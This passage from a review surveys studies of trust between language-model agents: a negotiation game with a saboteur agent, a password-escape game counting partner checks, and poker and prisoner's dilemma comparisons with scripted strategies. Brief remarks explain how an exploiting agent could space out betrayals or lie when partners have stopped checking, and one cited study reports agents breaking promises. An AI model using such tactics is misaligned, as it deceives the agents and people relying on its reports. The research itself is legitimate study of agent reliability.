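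- **Beta score:** the version with forgetting, based on the model's own counts of good and bad acts.
- **Rubric:** the model calculates five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party helped to block a deal that failed by one vote, and decides how much weight to give each.
- **Free-form:** the model judges each party by criteria of its own choosing.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in about 95% of games even without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

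The agents found the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, honest agents gave it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of cases in the main set of games, against 25% for random scores. Gemini did best with free-form judgement, followed by the beta score and then the rubric, and for Grok the order was reversed. Only the beta score averaged at least 89% throughout.

However, the saboteur's beta score stood out mainly because honest parties scored higher. Their scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a newcomer's 0.5. Rejecting deals didn't count as a bad act in itself, so a saboteur that posed as a tough bargainer received few bad marks. An agent that trusted everyone above a fixed cutoff might not have noticed it.

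Another weakness of free-form scores was that they varied with the role of the agent giving them. In the main games, some Grok agents were *hard bargainers*, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. When agents were given advice on how to use trust, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the more accommodating agents gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took the saboteur's constant refusals as a sign of reliability.

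### The trust-agreement gap

Identifying the saboteur didn't by itself lead to more deals. Agents given only their scores and an explanation of the scores showed no significant improvement over agents without scores.

Other agents also received advice on using the scores. They were told that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that they should stop trying to persuade a party that would never vote for their deal. With both the scores and the advice, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without trust scores. The largest increase, from 45.5% to 68.5%, came in a second set of games with only one hard bargainer. Gemini, which formed the most accurate scores, gained at most 16 points.

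The *trust-agreement gap* is the amount of agreement that agents lose by not using their trust scores as well as they could:

gap = sup α(*I*) − α(*I*₀)

Here α is the probability of reaching agreement, *I*₀ is the agents' current instruction, and "sup" means the highest value that any instruction *I* could reach or approach. The model and trust scores stay the same, and only the instruction about using them changes.

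Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that does better gives a minimum size for the gap. Sarker and colleagues therefore gave Grok agents that had the advice the scores that Grok agents had formed without it. The table shows the agreement rates in the games with one hard bargainer.

| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, with advice | New scores, formed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
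| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With beta scores, the gap is at least 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have avoided almost half the failures. Forming new scores under the advice made no clear further difference. In the games with two hard bargainers, the measured gaps were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

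The 30.5 points may not all reflect good use of trust. Grok agents agreed 45.5% of the time without any scores, so beta scores without advice may have reduced agreement. Agents with the same advice but random scores agreed 55.5% of the time, which suggests that some of the advice may help whatever the scores, although this increase could also be chance. Agreement was significantly higher with accurate free-form scores than with random ones, by 13 points.

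A saboteur can keep blocking deals even after the other parties have identified it. Many negotiations failed by a single vote. A deal can survive one rejection, but the saboteur casts that one, so a single honest party that holds out for more is enough to block it. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The party that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but its reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it realised the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

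### How trust forms, breaks and recovers

The negotiators could not check what others told them. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents spend on checking each other. Four agents must escape a room, and each knows one part of a four-part password. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part. Somebody must then volunteer the full password, and the volunteer dies if it is wrong. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random.

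Three of the agents ran on the same language model, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose errors Chen controlled. The other three had to infer those errors from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death. Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games where the partner was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
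|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks than the same models did without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checks. It also identified the saboteur accurately in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations but gained little from this, so its beliefs about partners may have little effect on what it does.

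These totals include checks on the other agents, which ran on the same model. Chen also reports the share of checks aimed at the scripted partner. For Claude Opus 4.6, the totals and shares together imply that checks on that partner fell from about 1.2 per game to about one every six games. An exploiter who had earned this much trust could give a wrong answer with little risk that anyone would check it first.

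The models resumed some of their checks after a partner failed. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong in the next two, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.51 checks per game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.87. A single failure in the first game had less consistent effects. It kept Gemini 3.1 Pro from reducing its checks but made no difference to Sonnet's average. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, and that partner's share of GPT-5.1's checks rose from 7% to 48%. The Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, so the partner that had failed received no more than its usual share.

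The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after errors in the first two games, but only 24% after errors in games 1 and 5, about the same as after a single error. Opus showed a smaller difference, 53% against 37%. Neither model's total number of checks changed much. An exploiter could take advantage of this by spacing out its betrayals, whereas a plain beta score would count two betrayals the same however far apart they were.

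Building a good record before failing helped a partner with Opus but may have backfired with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. The other two models were more suspicious of the partner that had started well. That partner's failures were also more recent, which could explain their suspicion but makes Opus's leniency more striking. These comparisons rest on ten runs per condition, so the differences between models are only suggestive.

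Trusting the partner worked well in this game. GPT-5.1 earned the most in every condition, including those with several failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least, and in the conditions with failures, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But the game has a heavy penalty for delay, and the scripted partner's errors followed a fixed schedule. A partner that gave wrong answers only in games where nobody was checking could do much more damage to the models that had stopped checking.

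## How do language-model agents play differently from scripted strategies?

Most trust models assume that a player has a fixed type, which its actions gradually reveal. A scripted agent fits this assumption exactly, but a language-model agent's type may change during the game, and a trust model can then assign high confidence to a description that is no longer true.

Suppose a buyer knows that a seller runs one of two scripts. The reliable script honours 80% of deals at random, the unreliable one honours 40%, and the buyer initially thinks they are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each honoured deal multiplies the odds that the seller is running the reliable script by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each betrayal multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A reliable seller typically honours eight of ten deals and betrays the buyer in two, which multiplies the odds by 2⁸/3², or about 28.

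If the seller switches to the unreliable script after 20 deals, the next ten deals typically include six betrayals. Together, those ten deals divide the odds by 3⁶/2⁴, or about 46.

| Deals so far | Odds on the reliable script | Buyer's estimate that the next deal will be honoured | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 28 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 20 (the seller switches) | 809 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
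| 30 | 18 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.39 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

After 12 betrayals in the last 20 deals, the buyer's estimate is still just above 1/2, so it keeps trusting. A buyer who allowed for a 1% chance of a switch before each deal would never start a deal more than 99% sure. Ten deals under the new rule would bring the odds down to about 2 to 1 or less, instead of 18 to 1. As with forgetting, this buyer would also place less trust in a seller who never changes.

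An observer can also remain unsure which script an agent is following if different scripts produce the same moves. For example, *grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. It plays exactly like tit for tat until somebody defects.

### Players who always go all in, or always fold

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six language models play 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em at the same tables as two scripted agents. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. One scripted agent bet all its chips whenever it could, and the other folded whenever it could.

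The language models each won an average of 402 to 700 chips per hand, in a game where the big blind was 100. About 99% of their winnings came from the all-in player, who lost an average of 3,321 chips per hand. The player who always folded lost only 20, roughly the amount of its compulsory bets.

Yue and colleagues also report that the models folded more, which they take as a sign of adaptation. Fold rates ranged from 80.1% to 89.6%, compared with 71.4% to 90.5% when the six models played only each other. But DeepSeek had the 90.5% rate, so its rate must have fallen. The tables also grew from six players to eight, which is a reason to fold more regardless of who the added players are.

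A player should usually fold a weak hand to an all-in bet, even against a new opponent, so the models could have beaten this script without learning anything about it. A change over time in how often they called the all-in player would be evidence of learning, as would a difference between their responses to its bets and to equally large bets from others, but the averages show neither.

The same six models also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round, in which full cooperation pays each player 2 per round. Two simple scripted strategies, grim trigger and tit for tat, averaged 1.81 and 1.78. Only Qwen3-Max (1.87) and GPT-5-mini (1.84) scored higher than both, and DeepSeek came last with 1.65.

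### Does reading an opponent change play?

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what models learn about scripted opponents. Its Texas hold'em games mixed language models with programs following fixed strategies. Each language model kept a profile of every opponent, with numerical scores for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and revised it as the game went on. The language models also took turns auditing recorded decisions, with GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 among the auditors.

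The researchers knew how the scripted players behaved, so they could check whether each model ranked them in the right order. Every model's ranking for aggressiveness converged quickly. Rankings for risk tolerance differed between models, probably because risk tolerance takes more interpretation to judge than aggressiveness, which can be measured by counting bets.

Wang and colleagues then altered one score in a profile, kept the rest of the prompt's wording the same, and had the model decide again. They repeated this 50 times for each model and direction of change. The models chose a different action in about 26% of cases, and nearly 90% of those switches went in the expected direction. Asking again with the original score also changed some decisions, but without the same clear direction.

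The profiles therefore influence play. But the set-up shows them to the model at every decision, and a model might use its impressions less if it had to recall them unprompted.

A more direct comparison would run one trust model on scripted and language-model players in the same hidden-information game, then compare the trust each player received with the money it won. Trust and winnings could easily diverge in poker, where a player who seems cautious can bluff more successfully. Nobody seems to have published such a study. *TriEx* includes both kinds of player, but its convergence test covers only beliefs about the scripted ones, and its test of altered profiles measures decisions rather than winnings.

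In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to score how well language models read their opponents. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 1,000 hands with no scripted players. Half of the score measured how much a model's mix of folds, calls and raises varied between opponents. For the other half, a panel of language models rated how specific the player's written remarks about opponents were.

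Grok 4 had the best score, 0.46 out of 1. It gained $3,705 in chips, second to Claude's $15,730. Singla and colleagues don't report the two halves of the score separately, so a model could have earned much of its score with perceptive remarks that never affected its play.

Even the half based on actions is hard to interpret, because a script's mix of actions can vary between opponents even when it has no model of any of them. For example, a script that folds weak hands to any raise will fold more often against an opponent who raises a lot.

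Individual hands are more suggestive. In one, Claude had noted that Grok tended to fold when re-raised and gave this as a reason for re-raising, and Grok folded. Deleting the note and replaying the decision, much as Wang and colleagues did with their profiles, would show whether the note affected Claude's choice.

A model may also write a sound assessment of the game and then not act on it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a gap between reasoning and action in models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Most of the models tested also did worse than conventional poker algorithms, though each pairing lasted only 100 games.

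### One model, several strategies

A script with no random element always responds to the same history in the same way, but language models often don't. Yue and colleagues print the moves from ten prisoner's dilemma matches between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, lasting from 2 to 12 rounds. In five matches, both players cooperated in every round, while in the other five they mostly defected.

The outcome of each match depended on the first round. Gemini opened by cooperating in all ten matches, while DeepSeek cooperated in five and defected in five. Every match that began with mutual cooperation stayed cooperative to the end, and every match that began with a defection went badly.

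Gemini's response to betrayal varied too. In four of the bad matches, DeepSeek cooperated at least once after its opening defection. Gemini cooperated in return in one of them, exactly as tit for tat would. In the other three it kept defecting to the end, as grim trigger would. Ten short matches are a small sample, but they show why a record from one match can be a poor guide to the next, since an observer who saw only DeepSeek's cooperative matches would have had no warning that it would defect in others.

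Some models are much steadier. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), four small open models played 15-round prisoner's dilemmas against a GPT-4.1 mini agent with a fixed prompt. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B cooperated in every round of most sessions at both of the main *temperatures* tested (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words).

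Gemma 3 12B was less predictable. At a temperature of 0.3, its moves most often matched always cooperate, grim trigger and *win-stay-lose-shift*, which repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches otherwise. At 0.7, they mainly matched tit for tat and always cooperate. A trust model that had inferred Gemma's type at one temperature might therefore have had to infer it again at the other.

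How steadily a language model plays can also depend on the game. *When Agents Lie* reports that the same model might break a few of its promises in one game and nearly all of them in another. In the paper's Weakest Link game, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents were almost as regular as scripts could be, earning exactly 5 in every round, but the same model's payoffs in the El Farol Bar game ranged from −5 to 10.

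### Fitting known strategies to the moves

If language models followed simple rules, an observer could identify a model's rule and predict its next move. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues looked for such rules in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They first trained a neural network on games played by scripted agents to recognise four strategies from the moves: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift. The network identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time, even when 5% of the moves were random errors.

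Finally, they applied the network to games between language models and kept only those in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each agent. These were the most common labels:

| Model | Most common strategy | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Win-stay-lose-shift | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | Win-stay-lose-shift | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always cooperate | 31.7% |
| Mistral Large | Tit for tat | 29.9% |

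(The paper's conclusion gives a different account of Llama, describing it as frequently defecting in every round.)

No strategy accounts for even half of any model's labels, so an agent's model would be a weak guide to its strategy. The fits are also looser than the 94% suggests, because that figure comes from scripted games. The network has to choose one of four strategies, so a high probability means that one fits much better than the other three, which can happen even if the agent follows none of them. Dropping the less certain games also removes many in which a model played unlike any script. The shares therefore don't measure how often language models behave like scripts.

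Ten rounds are often too few to tell the strategies apart. If both players cooperate throughout, the strategies "always cooperate", "tit for tat" and "win-stay-lose-shift" predict every move equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. Huynh and colleagues recognise this problem and use fixed rules to add every label that matches the moves. A game of unbroken cooperation can then count towards three strategies, so a large share for win-stay-lose-shift may partly reflect frequent cooperation. The labels in Leon and colleagues' study have a similar weakness, since both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds.

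To tell always cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift apart, a partner could deliberately defect once and then go back to cooperating. Always cooperate would keep cooperating, tit for tat would retaliate once, and win-stay-lose-shift would retaliate and then keep defecting. Another useful test would be to fit a strategy to the first half of a long game and count how many of the later moves it predicts.

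Earlier studies used models that are now long out of date. According to Leon and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended not to defect first, and their willingness to forgive changed sharply when opponents defected about 30% of the time. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 2 did well in games that reward self-interest but less well in games that require coordination.

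### Wording, stakes and the last round

Tit for tat plays the same way regardless of the language of the rules or the size of the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or 10. This doesn't change which move has the higher payoff, but GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were smaller, while Mistral Large tended to defect more when they were larger.

The same study also included a three-player game in which agents could contribute to a shared pool, with prompts in English or Vietnamese. When the prompt gave the agents a cooperative personality, the language changed the contribution rate by up to 29 percentage points. For the prisoner's dilemma, the main text reports the most constant defection under Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese, but the appendix reports the most under English prompts. Language clearly affected play, but these results are too inconsistent to predict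 how an agent will play.

Personality descriptions also affected how agents played. In Leon and colleagues' study, agents playing trusting or dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, and agents playing analytical ones were more likely to betray a cooperating partner. Only two of the twenty characters were analytical, so that result may reflect those two descriptions more than analytical people in general.

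A script also does not adjust for the end of the game unless its author gave it a rule for the last round. In the shared-pool game, the agents knew there would be ten rounds. Contributing 10 returned at most 9.67 to the contributor, so a purely selfish agent would never contribute. The models typically began by contributing 40% to 60% of the time and contributed less as the game went on.

The decline in contributions resembles the late betrayals that reputation theory predicts, but it started in the early rounds. The agents may have stopped contributing because others had. Running the same game without telling the agents its length would help separate the two explanations.

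In Yue and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the models knew the chance that the game would continue after each round, but they had no known last round to exploit. Most earned their highest average payoff when that chance implied a game of about 13 rounds, and the models' ranking changed with the expected length. Tit for tat doesn't take the chance of continuing into account.

### Prompt, memory or model?

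Some of these differences may come from how researchers set up the agents. For example, in Yue and colleagues' poker games, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose to put money in the pot in only 9% of hands, the lowest rate of the six models. In Singla and colleagues' games, DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in more than 20%. A script with a fixed list of playable hands would have played about the same share of hands in both.

The two studies used different versions of the model, and nearly everything else differed too. Yue and colleagues prompted the models to play aggressively and not be timid, which makes DeepSeek's caution in that study even more surprising. Players in both studies started with 100 times the big blind, but in Singla and colleagues' study the big blind rose tenfold during each 20-hand session, which pressures players to enter more pots before the compulsory bets use up their chips.

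The two studies also gave the models different kinds of memory. Yue and colleagues' poker players saw a short history of recent actions, too little to build a long record of an opponent. Singla and colleagues' players kept notebooks and could carry them from one session to the next. The researchers compared sessions with and without notes from earlier play for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2. None of the differences was statistically clear after ten pairs of sessions. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about which sessions had the notes, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

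More memory would help only if the model drew the right conclusions from it, and Llama 3.1 70B often failed to do so in Ilanyan and Jain's poker games. Memory can also give players that run on the same model different reputations, as it did in Ellawela's Avalon games. Identical scripts could acquire different reputations too, but a language-model agent may change how it plays because of notes it reads about the other players.

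The effect of a model's age is the hardest to isolate, because studies of newer models usually also change the game. Leon and colleagues describe one exception, in which Sakai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personalities in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agreeable personality could lead all three to cooperate, so at least this sensitivity to the prompt persisted in the newer models.
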